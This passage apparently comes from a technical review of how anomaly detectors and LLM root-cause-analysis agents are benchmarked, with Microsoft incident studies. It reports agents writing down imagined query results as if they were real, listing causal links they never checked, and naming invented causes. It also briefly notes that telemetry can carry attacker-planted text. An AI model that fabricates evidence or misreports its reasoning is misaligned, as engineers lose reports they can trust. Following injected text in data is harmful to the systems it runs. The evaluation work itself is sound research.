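Researchers often report the score at whichever threshold makes it highest, which raises the random detector's score further. If the detector flags 2% of points instead of 5%, its adjusted F1 rises to about 0.77. Longer anomalies also raise its score. If the 500 abnormal points formed one unbroken stretch, flagging 0.7% of points at random would give an adjusted F1 of about 0.92.

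*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared random scores with seven published detectors on five widely used datasets. It also included two untrained baselines, one using the size of the readings as the anomaly score and the other using a neural network with random weights. The table gives F1 scores, with the better of the two baselines in the last column.

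| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best published detector, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best published detector, unadjusted | Untrained baseline, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Water distribution | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Mars rover | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| NASA satellite | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
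| Servers | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

With point adjustment, random scores matched or beat every published detector on four of the five datasets. The exception was the server dataset, which is the closest of the five to AIOps. Its abnormal stretches average 90 readings, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets, so a random flag is less likely to land in one. Without adjustment, the published detectors beat random guessing on the server dataset, but the best one only slightly outperformed the untrained baseline.

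It is still reasonable to treat one alert as enough, and several variants keep this idea while making it harder to score well by guessing. Kim and colleagues suggested crediting a stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K at 20, the random detector in the worked example would almost never flag enough of a stretch to get credit, and its F1 would stay at 0.05. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score that calculates recall over stretches and precision over individual points. The random detector would score about 0.10.

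Neither variant rewards an early alert. Wu and Keogh give the example of a weakening pump that spoils a batch every night for ten nights. Catching the problem on the first night can save ten batches, while catching it only on the last saves one. Another variant in *Navigating the Metric Maze* counts an anomalous stretch as detected only if the detector flags one of its first few points. With a limit of five points, the random detector would score about 0.21. This variant is probably the most useful for operations teams, since an alert near the end of an outage is of little use.

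Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) lists it among "widely adopted" measures, although it also reports the unadjusted F1 and a version of the K% rule. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) reports its own detector's F1 with and without adjustment. On NASA's satellite data, the score is 0.30 without adjustment and 0.90 with it, while on another dataset it is 0.22 either way. Anyone comparing vendors' F1 scores should therefore ask whether the tester used point adjustment.

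### The measures that replaced it

Many newer comparisons use VUS-PR, short for "volume under the surface, precision–recall". It is based on the precision–recall curve, which shows a detector's precision at each level of recall as the threshold changes. The area under this curve is roughly the detector's average precision, and a perfect detector scores 1. VUS-PR repeats the calculation with increasingly wide margins around each labelled stretch and combines the results, so a slightly early or late detection gets partial credit. Liu and Paparrizos chose it after testing ten measures on artificial examples and on deliberately shifted labels.

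In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random guessing could also score well on the replacements. For each of the 250 series in the UCR archive, Lyu counted random guessing as a success if it reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The results depended on how many random attempts Lyu allowed before reporting the best one.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
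|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 rewards flags that are close in time to a real anomaly, and it is so lenient that a single random attempt typically scores 0.68. VUS-ROC is based on the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate. A random detector scores around 0.5 or 0.6, and chance can raise the score much higher when a series has only one anomaly. Chance raises VUS-PR scores much less, because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of abnormal points, which is typically 0.34% in this archive.

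Many researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. Reporting only the best run exploits luck, just as submitting random numbers as a detector would. Lyu recommends reporting single runs or stating how many there were. Researchers still have not agreed on a single best measure. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 measures and concludes that flawed evaluation is largely why nobody can be sure which detectors work best.

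### Simple, deep and foundation models

For years, papers tended to choose their own datasets and rules. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) notes that papers reported considerably different results even on the same dataset. In *TAB* (2025), Qiu, Li and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of anomaly detection and found that more than half used four or fewer multivariate datasets, which record several metrics at once. Some studies had even tuned their detectors on part of the test data.

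TSB-UAD, an early shared test suite, covered only single metrics, and its compilers did not check the series by hand. Liu and Paparrizos introduced its successor, TSB-AD, in 2024. It contains 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets, and 200 of the series are multivariate. They tested 40 detectors on it, after tuning each one on separate data.

A version of principal component analysis (PCA), a long-established statistical technique, performed best on single metrics. It summarises short windows of a metric by their main patterns of variation and treats whatever doesn't fit as suspicious. Only two ordinary neural networks made the top 12. Neural networks did better on multivariate data, but the successful ones were simple. A plain convolutional network and PCA both scored about 0.31, while the best detector built on a transformer, the design behind large language models, scored 0.18.

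Many deep detectors score readings by their reconstruction error. Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues (2026) argue in *LEAP* that a network powerful enough to reproduce complicated normal behaviour can also learn to reproduce the anomalies, so the error stays low when it should rise. Their detector, LEAP, hides part of the recording from the network and makes it predict the missing part from the rest, so it can't simply copy. LEAP also checks whether the overall shape of each window resembles anything in the training data.

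By late 2026, scores on TSB-AD were well above those of 2024. All scores below are VUS-PR, measured on the same 350 single-metric and 180 multivariate series.

| Detector | Single metric | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, a classical statistical method | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| MMPAD, which looks for the stretch least like any other | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Ten simple statistics | 0.53 | – |
| Time-RCD with MAFT, a foundation model | 0.59 | – |
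| LEAP, a deep network | 0.62 | 0.52 |

A foundation model here is a large network already trained on many other time series. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues tested such models on 1,635 single-metric series and 29 multivariate datasets and judged them relatively poor at anomaly detection. The best ones have since overtaken most other detectors on single metrics. Some may have been trained on the test data, however, which is a reason for caution. Liu and Paparrizos point out that the training data of one early foundation model included anomaly-detection datasets.

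In *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt (2026) calculated ten simple statistics for each window of a time series, such as its spread and how often it crosses zero. They flagged windows whose values were far from the median for that series. The method uses no neural network, but it scored higher than every trained neural network on the public leaderboard at the time, except foundation models.

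Changing the set of statistics moved the score by up to 0.23, while changing the method for selecting among them moved it by only 0.03. The original ten did not include a metric's average level, for example, so the detector could not detect an anomaly that was only a shift to a new level. Attia El Hili and colleagues showed a language model plots of normal and abnormal windows and asked it to write new statistics. Adding these to the original ten raised the score to 0.588, matching the best foundation model. A team can list the faults it fears most and check that each would change something its detector measures.

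Deep networks therefore no longer lose to simple methods, as they often did in 2024, but their lead is modest. Simple methods can still win on other collections. On the 19 datasets of mTSBench, PCA was the best of 24 earlier detectors, with a score of 0.33. *CRAFTIIF* raised this to 0.46 with a version of isolation forest, a 2008 method that measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest. Moya-Mota and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, because published scores come from different implementations.

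A detector's performance also depends on the type of anomaly. Qiu and colleagues and Liu and Paparrizos both found that deep and foundation models were relatively good at detecting isolated abnormal points, while classical methods were better at detecting abnormal stretches. A single extreme reading from a failed health check is an isolated point, and a batch job that distorts the daily traffic pattern for an hour produces an abnormal stretch. A company that faces both may want more than one detector.

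### Retraining as the data changes

Most of these tests involve training a detector only once. To measure the effect of concept drift, researchers train a detector on the early part of a recording and test it on successive later periods. They can then compare rules for retraining.

Much of this work concerns models that predict failures rather than detect them. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used to retrain such models on three public datasets. One holds about 7 million daily records of hard disks at the storage company Backblaze, and the other two record computing jobs at Google and Alibaba. Retraining only on recent data used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history, and earlier research had found that both approaches preserved accuracy. Retraining only when a drift detector reported a change used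 up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, but the saving depended heavily on which detector was used.

Lyu and colleagues (a different Lyu from the one who tested the scoring measures) earlier found that failure-prediction models need periodic updates to stay accurate, and that more frequent updates usually help. They also tried retraining whenever a model's error rose significantly. This approach requires labelled outcomes, which few operations teams have.

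Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues studied ING's forecasting models, which predict processor and memory use two weeks ahead. They compared monthly retraining with retraining only after detected drift, using 16 metrics from eight machines recorded over about nine months of 2023. Retraining only after drift reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. It made forecasts more accurate for seven metrics, less accurate for eight and no different for one. The changes ranged from a 6.7% improvement to a 19.2% deterioration.

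Across all 16 metrics, results worsened by about 0.8% on average. Without one machine, the average would have been an improvement of roughly the same size. That machine's workload changed often, suddenly and briefly. After detecting a change, the drift detector stopped checking until it had collected enough new data for comparison, and it missed other large changes in the meantime. The model's first retraining also came too early to include much of the new pattern. The researchers suggest keeping a fixed retraining schedule for machines like this one and using drift detection for the rest.

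The researchers also tested models that they never retrained. Forecast error stayed fairly steady for most processor metrics, but for memory it rose gradually on five of the eight machines. The right retraining schedule therefore seems to depend on the metric, and a team can find it by testing different schedules on its own historical data. The researchers measured only the forecasts, so the study doesn't show how drift affects alerts. A detector that scores the gap between forecast and reading would probably raise more false alarms as its forecasts got worse.

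### What recordings leave out

A precision figure from a benchmark rarely carries over to live monitoring, because anomalies are much more common in the test data. About 4.2% of readings in the server dataset are abnormal. In the Backblaze data, only 0.05% of daily records come just before a disk failure. By the base-rate formula, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 78% at the server dataset's anomaly rate and 4% at the Backblaze rate.

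Many tests also give the detector information it would not have in real time. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) follows the usual practice on TSB-AD of rescaling each metric by its average and spread over the whole recording, which includes readings from after the anomaly. The ten-statistic detector compares each window with the median of the entire series, so a live version would have to use past data and might do worse. VUS-PR covers all possible thresholds, so it does not measure the difficulty of choosing one in advance, as a team must do in practice.

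Benchmarks contain only faults that someone noticed and labelled. Liu and Paparrizos also removed series in which the data alone did not reveal the anomaly. For one part of the collection, they kept only series on which at least one existing detector scored relatively well. This selection makes comparisons fairer, but it probably makes recall look better than it would be in practice, because a gray failure that leaves no sign in the recorded metrics is never counted as a miss.

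Benchmark labels may not suit a particular team. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues from an industry perspective that the same event can be an anomaly in one application and normal in another. *CAPMix* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, where a standard detector repeatedly flagged fluctuations caused by routine operations such as automatic scaling and canary releases, sometimes all day. Researchers can add artificial faults to the training data to help a detector distinguish failures from routine fluctuations, but if these faults don't resemble real failures, the detector learns the wrong patterns.

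Benchmark scores also rarely reflect the cost of training and maintaining models. Many benchmarks train a separate model for each series, but *TimeSeriesBench* describes maintaining one model per metric as unaffordable in practice. A company with 10,000 metrics might reasonably accept a slightly lower score from a detector that needs no training.

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for operations tools from E0, an untested concept, to E4, a controlled comparison in a live system that measures recovery and harmful side effects. A public benchmark is E1. Replaying a company's own past incidents is E2, which is more realistic but still benefits from hindsight. Only E4 evidence can establish that a tool improves outcomes such as outage length.

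Replaying a recorded incident cannot show how people would have responded to a detector's alert, because the recording contains only what they did without it. A replay might show that a detector would have raised an alert about the payment leak 20 minutes before the first customer complained. That alert would have shortened the outage only if the engineer on duty had opened it, believed it and known what to do. An engineer who had dismissed 30 false alarms from the same detector that morning might not have opened it.

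## Benchmark tests of AI agents that diagnose and repair faults

An AI agent can investigate every alert, however many false alarms came before it, so its value depends on how often its diagnosis is right. In tests from late 2026, the best agents ranked a faulty component first in nearly nine out of ten cases. The top score on a test with stricter scoring is 56%. There are fewer results for repairs, and they are older.

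### How researchers test an agent

Researchers usually start with a demonstration system, such as an online shop made of a dozen microservices, and send artificial traffic through it. They then inject a fault, for example by filling a disk, delaying network packets or deploying a faulty version of one service. Because they chose the fault, they know the correct diagnosis.

In a replay test, researchers record the telemetry from before and during a fault and give the agent the recording. In a live test, the system is still running, so the agent can also try to repair it. In both tests, the agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that supplies the model with data and carries out its queries. The agent submits an answer, which the researchers compare with the fault's known cause.

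Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a widely used replay test for root-cause analysis (RCA). It contains 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online marketplace, with over 68 GB of telemetry. For each question, the agent must identify one or more of three details: the component that failed, the reason and the time. An answer is correct only if every requested detail is right. The time must be within 60 seconds of the true one (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*). Half an hour of telemetry comes to about 2 GB, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent has to search it with code. In January 2025, the best result was 11.34%, from Microsoft's RCA-Agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

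### Scores in late 2026

The newest broad comparison, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), introduces RCAtlas, a collection of 90 cases selected from eight public datasets. The agent receives the incident period, a list of components and the telemetry, and returns a ranked list of suspects. The score is the share of cases in which the first suspect is a root cause.

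Codex, a general-purpose coding agent from OpenAI, scored 87.0% with the GPT-6.1 Sol model, averaged over three runs. A single run with more reasoning effort scored 88.9%, and each case cost about 26 cents and took just under five minutes. A random ranking scored 5.5%. The best method without a language model scored 38.9%, using much the same calculation as the payment detector's score.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes another replay test, with 59 incidents and a harsher scoring rule. An agent scores zero for an attempt if it misses any root cause. If it finds them all, its score is the percentage of the causes it listed that are real. In the payment example, an agent that blamed both the new release and the checkout service would score 50%. The top score was 47% when the test launched in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial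 Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

Scores on OpenRCA have also risen. Huang, Lyu and colleagues tested agents on the most recent fifth of the benchmark's cases in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026). Codex scored 44.9% with GPT-5.5 and 46.1% with GLM-5.2, averaged over the three systems. Microsoft's RCA-Agent scored 31.8% and 36.8% with the same models, so much of the improvement since 2025 probably came from better models rather than better harnesses. Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 58% when it could also use lessons from the earlier cases.

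| Test | What the agent has to get right | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAtlas | The first suspect is a root cause | 87.0% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenRCA, latest fifth | Every requested detail | 58% | GPT-5.5, with lessons from earlier cases |
| ITBench-AA | Every root cause, with a penalty for extra suspects | 56.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The table shows why a vendor's claim of "87% accurate" means little unless the vendor explains what counted as correct. It doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the tests also use different cases and models.

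An average score can also hide how much an agent's answers vary between runs. Bi and his co-authors ran Codex with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, three times on the same 90 cases, and it scored 62%, 69% and 76%. It solved about a third of the cases in some runs but not others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell to 7% or 8%. A team can therefore run a cheap agent several times and treat disagreement as a warning, although an agent can also give the same wrong answer every time.

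### Right answers with wrong reasoning

An agent can name the right component for the wrong reason. In the payment example, it might identify the payment service as the cause because that service is the slowest, and recommend giving it more memory. A test that checks only the component's name would count this answer as correct. An engineer who followed the advice would only delay the outage by a few hours, because the release with the memory leak would still be running.

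In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents name a faulty service without validly explaining how it led to the symptom. For 500 cases with injected faults, they traced each known fault forward to the symptom and labelled every step of the path. Across 11 leading models, agents named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. Nearly one in five correct identifications therefore lacked a valid explanation.

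The agents found the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases. An agent that finds one of two causes, or adds a wrong one, counts towards the 76.0% but not the 20.7%. An incomplete answer can still help an engineer investigate, but it is a weaker basis for an automatic repair, which might fix one cause and leave the other.

Some test cases are easy to guess. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in existing datasets, the faulty service also had the most prominent symptom. An agent could do well on such cases by always blaming the service that looks worst, which in the payment example might well be the checkout service.

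Benchmarks can also give marks for evidence. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) released 503 labelled cases from two public competitions that attracted more than 6,000 teams. One of their datasets, RCA100, labels the chain from cause to impact. In one case, errors in a payment service spread to checkout and then to customers' orders. To get full marks, the agent must name these steps and cite the right readings, such as at least 882 errors at the payment service.

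Evidence makes up only 30% of the score on RCA100, though, and 10% on the larger dataset, AIOps2025. An agent that named the right component and fault type but cited no relevant evidence could therefore still score 70 out of 100 on RCA100 and 90 on AIOps2025. Conversely, an agent can lose marks for valid reasoning that the experts who labelled the case hadn't thought of, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. They published no scores for individual models.

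An agent that reports a correct causal path may not have followed it during its investigation. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), each agent describes the path at the end of its investigation and may include links that it never checked with a query. Some of these paths could be plausible explanations that the model generated after choosing a root cause.

### Invented evidence and invented causes

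*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) tested six open-source models on 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and identified 16 common types of reasoning error. In one, according to the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the model writes down what a query might have returned, then reasons as if the query had really run. In another, the model keeps a belief after finding evidence against it. These errors were most pronounced in smaller models working through multi-step investigations, so the study may overstate how often the best models of late 2026 make them.

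A harness can make invented evidence easier to catch by recording every query and its result and requiring each claim in the diagnosis to cite one of these records. In the simplest method that Bi and colleagues tested, the model receives numbered items of evidence and cites the numbers in its answer, so an engineer can look up the log line behind a conclusion. A citation check can't detect when the agent has misinterpreted a real reading.

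Longer investigations can also lead agents to name false causes. At the launch of ITBench-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that kept investigating tended to list side effects, or the tool that had injected the fault, as causes. The second mistake is partly an artefact of the test, since the injection tool did cause the fault and would not exist in an ordinary outage.

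Most of these tests don't measure how often an agent invents a cause when nothing is wrong. OpenRCA, RCAtlas and ITBench-AA all give the agent a real incident, and Gopal and Krishnan told their agent how many root causes to look for. In the earlier example of a detector with 50% precision, 15 of its 30 alerts were false alarms. An agent with 87% accuracy on real faults would correctly diagnose about 13 of the other 15. If it also produced a cause for every false alarm, only about 13 of its 30 diagnoses would be right. Before relying on an agent, a team can test it on old false alarms to measure how often it invents a cause.

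Telemetry can also contain text that misleads an agent, whether by accident or because an attacker put it there, so a harness must treat all telemetry as untrusted data and never as instructions.

### Written procedures and free investigation

Some researchers have built agents around the standard operating procedures that operations teams write for their engineers. One of these agents, Flow-of-Action, uses the procedures to guide its diagnosis and reduce hallucinations, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). Its creators released no code, so Bi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and compared it with agents that choose every step themselves. The scores below are averages over the cheaper models in the study.

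| Method | Who decides what to look at | Score on RCAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model, which writes its own analysis code | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | The model, which writes database queries | 72.8% |
| One call to the model | Fixed rules select the evidence, and the model reasons over it | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | Written procedures, with some choices by the model | 53.3% |

In one case, a configuration fault in an online shop left the inventory service with no running copies, so requests to it failed. The shopping-cart service reported errors, and its logs filled with refused connections to inventory. The SQL agent counted the failing calls, found the refusals in the logs and checked inventory's traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. Flow-of-Action wrongly identified the cart service as the cause because it matched the incident to a general procedure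 that had no step for reading logs. The best statistical method also missed the fault because it detects only metrics that rise, and inventory's main symptom was a fall in traffic.

This comparison may be unfair to Flow-of-Action. In the original design, each alert includes the fault type, which the agent uses to pick a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have given away part of the answer. Following the original paper's examples, they also wrote the 12 procedures themselves, only four of which included logs. On the 17 cases with the most kinds of telemetry, Flow-of-Action scored 70.6%, the same as Codex. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the fixed steps caused the lower scores, which would require removing the steps from one agent and leaving everything else unchanged.

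Gopal and Krishnan ran an experiment close to this on OpenRCA. They extracted the abnormal readings in advance and gave GPT-5.2 the same evidence each time, but varied whether it also had a five-step procedure and a set of diagnostic rules. In the procedure, the model listed the anomalies, grouped them by time, analysed each group, favoured the earliest as the cause and reviewed its choice. The rules linked particular readings to particular faults, and a separate program had derived them from the agent's past failures on a sister system. The table shows how many of 78 new cases the agent solved completely.

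| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **With the procedure** | 11 | 28 |
| **Without the procedure** | 22 | 33 |

The gain from 11 to 28 with the rules remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Dropping the procedure also seemed to help, but those differences were not significant after the correction, so the safer conclusion is only that the procedure brought no visible benefit. Much of any harm may have come from the instruction to favour the earliest anomaly, because removing that instruction alone produced a net gain of eight cases. The readings are a minute apart, and a fault can spread through several services in less time, so the order in which anomalies appear is a poor guide to the cause.

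Huang, Lyu and their co-authors give an example of knowledge that a general agent lacks. An agent investigating slow responses in the telecom system blamed a counter of network errors because it had jumped the most. Engineers who knew the system would have ignored this counter, which is always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container (an isolated package in which a program runs). The change there was smaller but started from near zero.

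The OpsHarness agent harness stores lessons after each incident and tests each new one on other past cases before adopting it. Across two benchmarks and four models, it averaged 59.0%, compared with 36.1% for the same models in a general agent. It needs someone to confirm the cause after each incident. If an engineer closes a payment incident with "restarted, fixed", the harness could store restarting as the correct repair.

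*EviRCA* (2026) argues that letting a model explore raw telemetry is expensive and unstable, so it uses fixed code to extract the evidence before the model starts reasoning. The single-call method in the table above works similarly, but repeating the call can't recover evidence that the extraction rules left out. With GPT-6 Luna, this method failed all three runs on 26% of cases, compared with 14% to 16% for the two agents that investigate freely.

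A free agent also needs a capable model. With GPT-5.5, a general agent clearly beat Microsoft's RCA-Agent on OpenRCA. The two roughly tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the general agent lost with DeepSeek-V4, by 20.2% to 28.0%. The result can also depend on the monitored system. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited 16 methods on 11 subsystems and warn that a lead in the combined score doesn't show which systems it holds on. A team choosing between the two approaches should test both by replaying its own incidents. It could also give a free agent its written procedures as optional reference material, which Bi and colleagues suggest testing next.

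### Repairs in live test systems

Replay tests can't score a repair, because a recording doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. Three live environments can. Cai and colleagues count 88 tasks in AIOpsLab, 94 scenarios in ITBench and 114 problems in SREGym. ITBench-AA uses recordings of ITBench incidents. The live environments mostly score whether the agent succeeded, and sometimes how efficiently.

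Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab breaks the results down by stage, but most of its entries use GPT-4, which is several generations old.

| Agent | Detection | Localisation | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpsAgent (GPT-4) | 100% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
| FLASH (GPT-4) | 100% | 46% | 36% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a command line | 69% | 62% | 41% | 27% |

These scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026, but they illustrate that a repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis. FLASH succeeded at a larger share of repair tasks than of diagnosis tasks, perhaps because the tasks differed between stages, or because a restart can clear a symptom whatever its cause.

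In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the two systems that are allowed to change a live system both work within tight limits on their tools or on how they group changes. One such limit is to treat a repair as a transaction, a set of changes that software can undo together. The tool records the current state, makes the changes and checks the system's health, then restores the recorded state if health has worsened.

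Guaranteeing that such a tool never leaves a system worse than it found it would require several assumptions. Every action must be reversible, which rules out deleting data and may rule out restarts, because the tool can't restore a cache that a restart has emptied. The health check must measure what users experience, or a repair that causes a gray failure will pass. No other person or program can be changing the same settings at the same time, and the undo mechanism must not depend on anything the fault has broken. Even then, undoing a bad repair after three minutes doesn't recover the payments that failed in the meantime.

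### How injected faults differ from natural ones

Cai and colleagues found that many injected faults make poor test cases. Retries or automatic scaling sometimes hide the fault completely. Other faults trigger an alert but leave too little evidence for even an expert to reconstruct what happened. Others have an unintended effect, as when heavy load on a processor leads the operating system to kill a program for using too much memory. The researchers kept only cases in which an expert could trace the whole chain of events. Bi and colleagues similarly screened 542 cases and accepted 348. They rejected 56 of the others because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault.

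Fair scoring requires filtering, since nobody can grade an answer that the data doesn't support. But filtering also removes the kind of incident that engineers struggle with most, so agents will probably do worse on a company's real incidents than on these tests. The test systems are also small, often with around a dozen services, while a large company may run thousands.

Descriptions of the data can be misleading about whether the faults were injected deliberately. Microsoft presents OpenRCA's cases as real-world failures, but Bi and colleagues say the faults in all their sources, including OpenRCA, were injected by software tools, by competition organisers or in drills.

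Injected faults usually have a single cause and a clear beginning, whereas natural failures, as Cai and colleagues point out, often have several causes at once, come and go, or build up over a long time. A researcher who injects a memory leak into the payment service knows the minute it began and has a healthy period just before it for comparison. Bi and colleagues rejected 69 cases because that earlier period wasn't clean. A natural leak might have started with a release three weeks before the alert. Other teams would have made dozens of changes since then, and the hour before the alert would look almost as bad as the hour after it.

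## Studies of detection and automated repair in working clouds

Large cloud providers record the severity, cause and repair of each incident, and they also write a postmortem, a review of what went wrong, for serious ones. Researchers have used these records to study how often monitors detected natural faults in live clouds before people did. The reported share ranges from about half of incidents to 97%, probably largely because the studies count different things. There is much less evidence on automated repair. In the literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only one tool had been tested in a controlled comparison on a live system.

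### How often monitors notice first

*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (2023), by Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, counts the incidents that 306 Microsoft services recorded in 2022. Other studies cover narrower sets of incidents. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, examines 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and video service. Satarin (2023) presents its figures in slides of the same title. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), by Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, examines all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) also covers AI services.

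| Study | Incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ganatra and colleagues | All recorded incidents at 306 services | Monitors detected 96.7% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents in AI inference | Monitors raised an alert before customers did in 74% |
| *Generative AI Cloud Services* | Incidents in generative AI services | People reported 38.3%, which leaves 61.7% for monitors |
| *How to Fight Production Incidents?* | 152 severe incidents in Teams | Detection did not fail in 52%, and was unclear in 12% |

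The 96.7% can overstate the share of real faults that Microsoft's monitors catch, because the monitors create an incident record whenever their alert conditions are met, even if nothing is wrong. Suppose 100 real faults occur, of which monitors catch 70 and people report 30. If the monitors also file 800 records that nobody needs to act on, they account for 870 of the 900 records, or 96.7%, even though their recall is only 70%.

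Those numbers are invented, but real services also have false alarms. Ganatra and colleagues counted an incident as a false alarm if no engineer investigated it. Most services had few false alarms, but at some the proportion was high. At a few services, more than half of the monitors raised incidents that engineers investigated less than 10% of the time.

Studies of severe incidents avoid most of this noise but have the opposite bias. When a monitor catches a fault early and an engineer fixes it, the incident may never become severe enough to enter the sample. The results for Teams and AI inference could therefore make monitoring look worse than it is.

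The generative AI study also found that 11.0% of the incidents from monitors were false alarms, which implies a precision of 89%. Precision was far lower, at 0.3%, in the earlier example of a company checking 10,000 metrics every minute, but that example counted individual alerts rather than incidents.

Ganatra and colleagues found that incidents reported by customers took on average about 10.7 times as long to detect as those reported by monitors, and 3.75 times as long to mitigate. Better monitoring wouldn't necessarily have saved all of that time, because the faults that monitors miss are probably also harder to diagnose.

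### Why monitors miss faults

Ganatra and colleagues studied why monitors miss incidents by examining repair items, the follow-up tasks that teams set themselves after an incident. They counted an incident as missed if no monitor caught its early symptoms, even if one reported it after the damage was done. Using a keyword search, they found 973 completed repair items related to monitoring, each with a postmortem and a code change.

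The researchers labelled 200 of these by hand, with near-perfect agreement. They used GPT-3.5 to suggest labels for the rest and checked 400 of the suggestions, because in a trial its labels had matched the human ones only 73% of the time. After removing unclear cases, they analysed 579 repairs.

| Problem | Share of repairs | Share of these incidents that led to outages |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, although the telemetry existed | 40% | 26% |
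| Missing or unsuitable telemetry | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong alerting logic | 13% | 41% |
| Monitor's coverage too narrow | 10% | 35% |
| Inadequate documentation | 6% | 43% |
| Configuration bug in the monitor | 6% | 27% |

The remaining 6% did not concern monitoring. Threshold changes made up less than a fifth of the repairs to alerting logic, or about 2% of all repairs. Much of the research on detectors aims to separate normal readings from abnormal ones more accurately, which doesn't help with faults that no detector covers. The 2% figure may be too low, though, if engineers often adjust thresholds without creating a repair item.

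Nearly half of the new monitors checked for something specific to one service, which a general-purpose tool might not check for. But 29% were basic health checks, such as availability and response time, and another 7% covered problems like expired security certificates. A team can look for missing monitors of these last two kinds before an incident.

Teams also failed to learn from each other's incidents. In one case, a service lost its connection to a database and had no monitor for failed connections, so its team added one. When a second service later had a similar database problem, a person had to notice it. The two services shared many monitors and over 40% of the first one's dependencies. In *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services* (2024), Microsoft researchers describe a tool they have since built that suggests what each service should monitor. They evaluated its recommendations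 and surveyed engineers about them. A stronger test would be whether teams that adopt the suggestions then miss fewer incidents.

Services with a service-level agreement, a formal commitment on performance, were less likely to lack monitors but needed more repairs to monitors whose coverage was too narrow. Wrong alerting logic led to outages more often than missing monitors did. In many outages, a monitor had already reported a less severe incident, but the engineer on duty didn't act because no guide explained what the alert meant. An evaluation of the detector would count these alerts as correct, even though the outages still happened.

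The Teams study found a different mix of causes. According to Satarin's summary, monitors had bugs in 10.5% of incidents, were absent in 8.6% and lacked the necessary telemetry in another 8.6%. In 4.6%, monitoring could not have detected the problem. Failures in other services Teams depended on accounted for 42% of these undetectable cases. Ganatra and colleagues would rarely have seen such cases, because they started from completed repairs to monitoring.

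Code bugs caused 70% of the Teams incidents that had no monitor. The researchers therefore recommend testing code changes better instead of relying on monitoring to catch bugs after release.

A newer problem is that an AI model can return a useless answer without raising an error. According to the generative AI study, users often report such answers themselves. The study found 25.9 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported in generative AI services, compared with 74.4 in other cloud services. Many of the monitors were adapted from other kinds of service and don't yet fit generative AI well.

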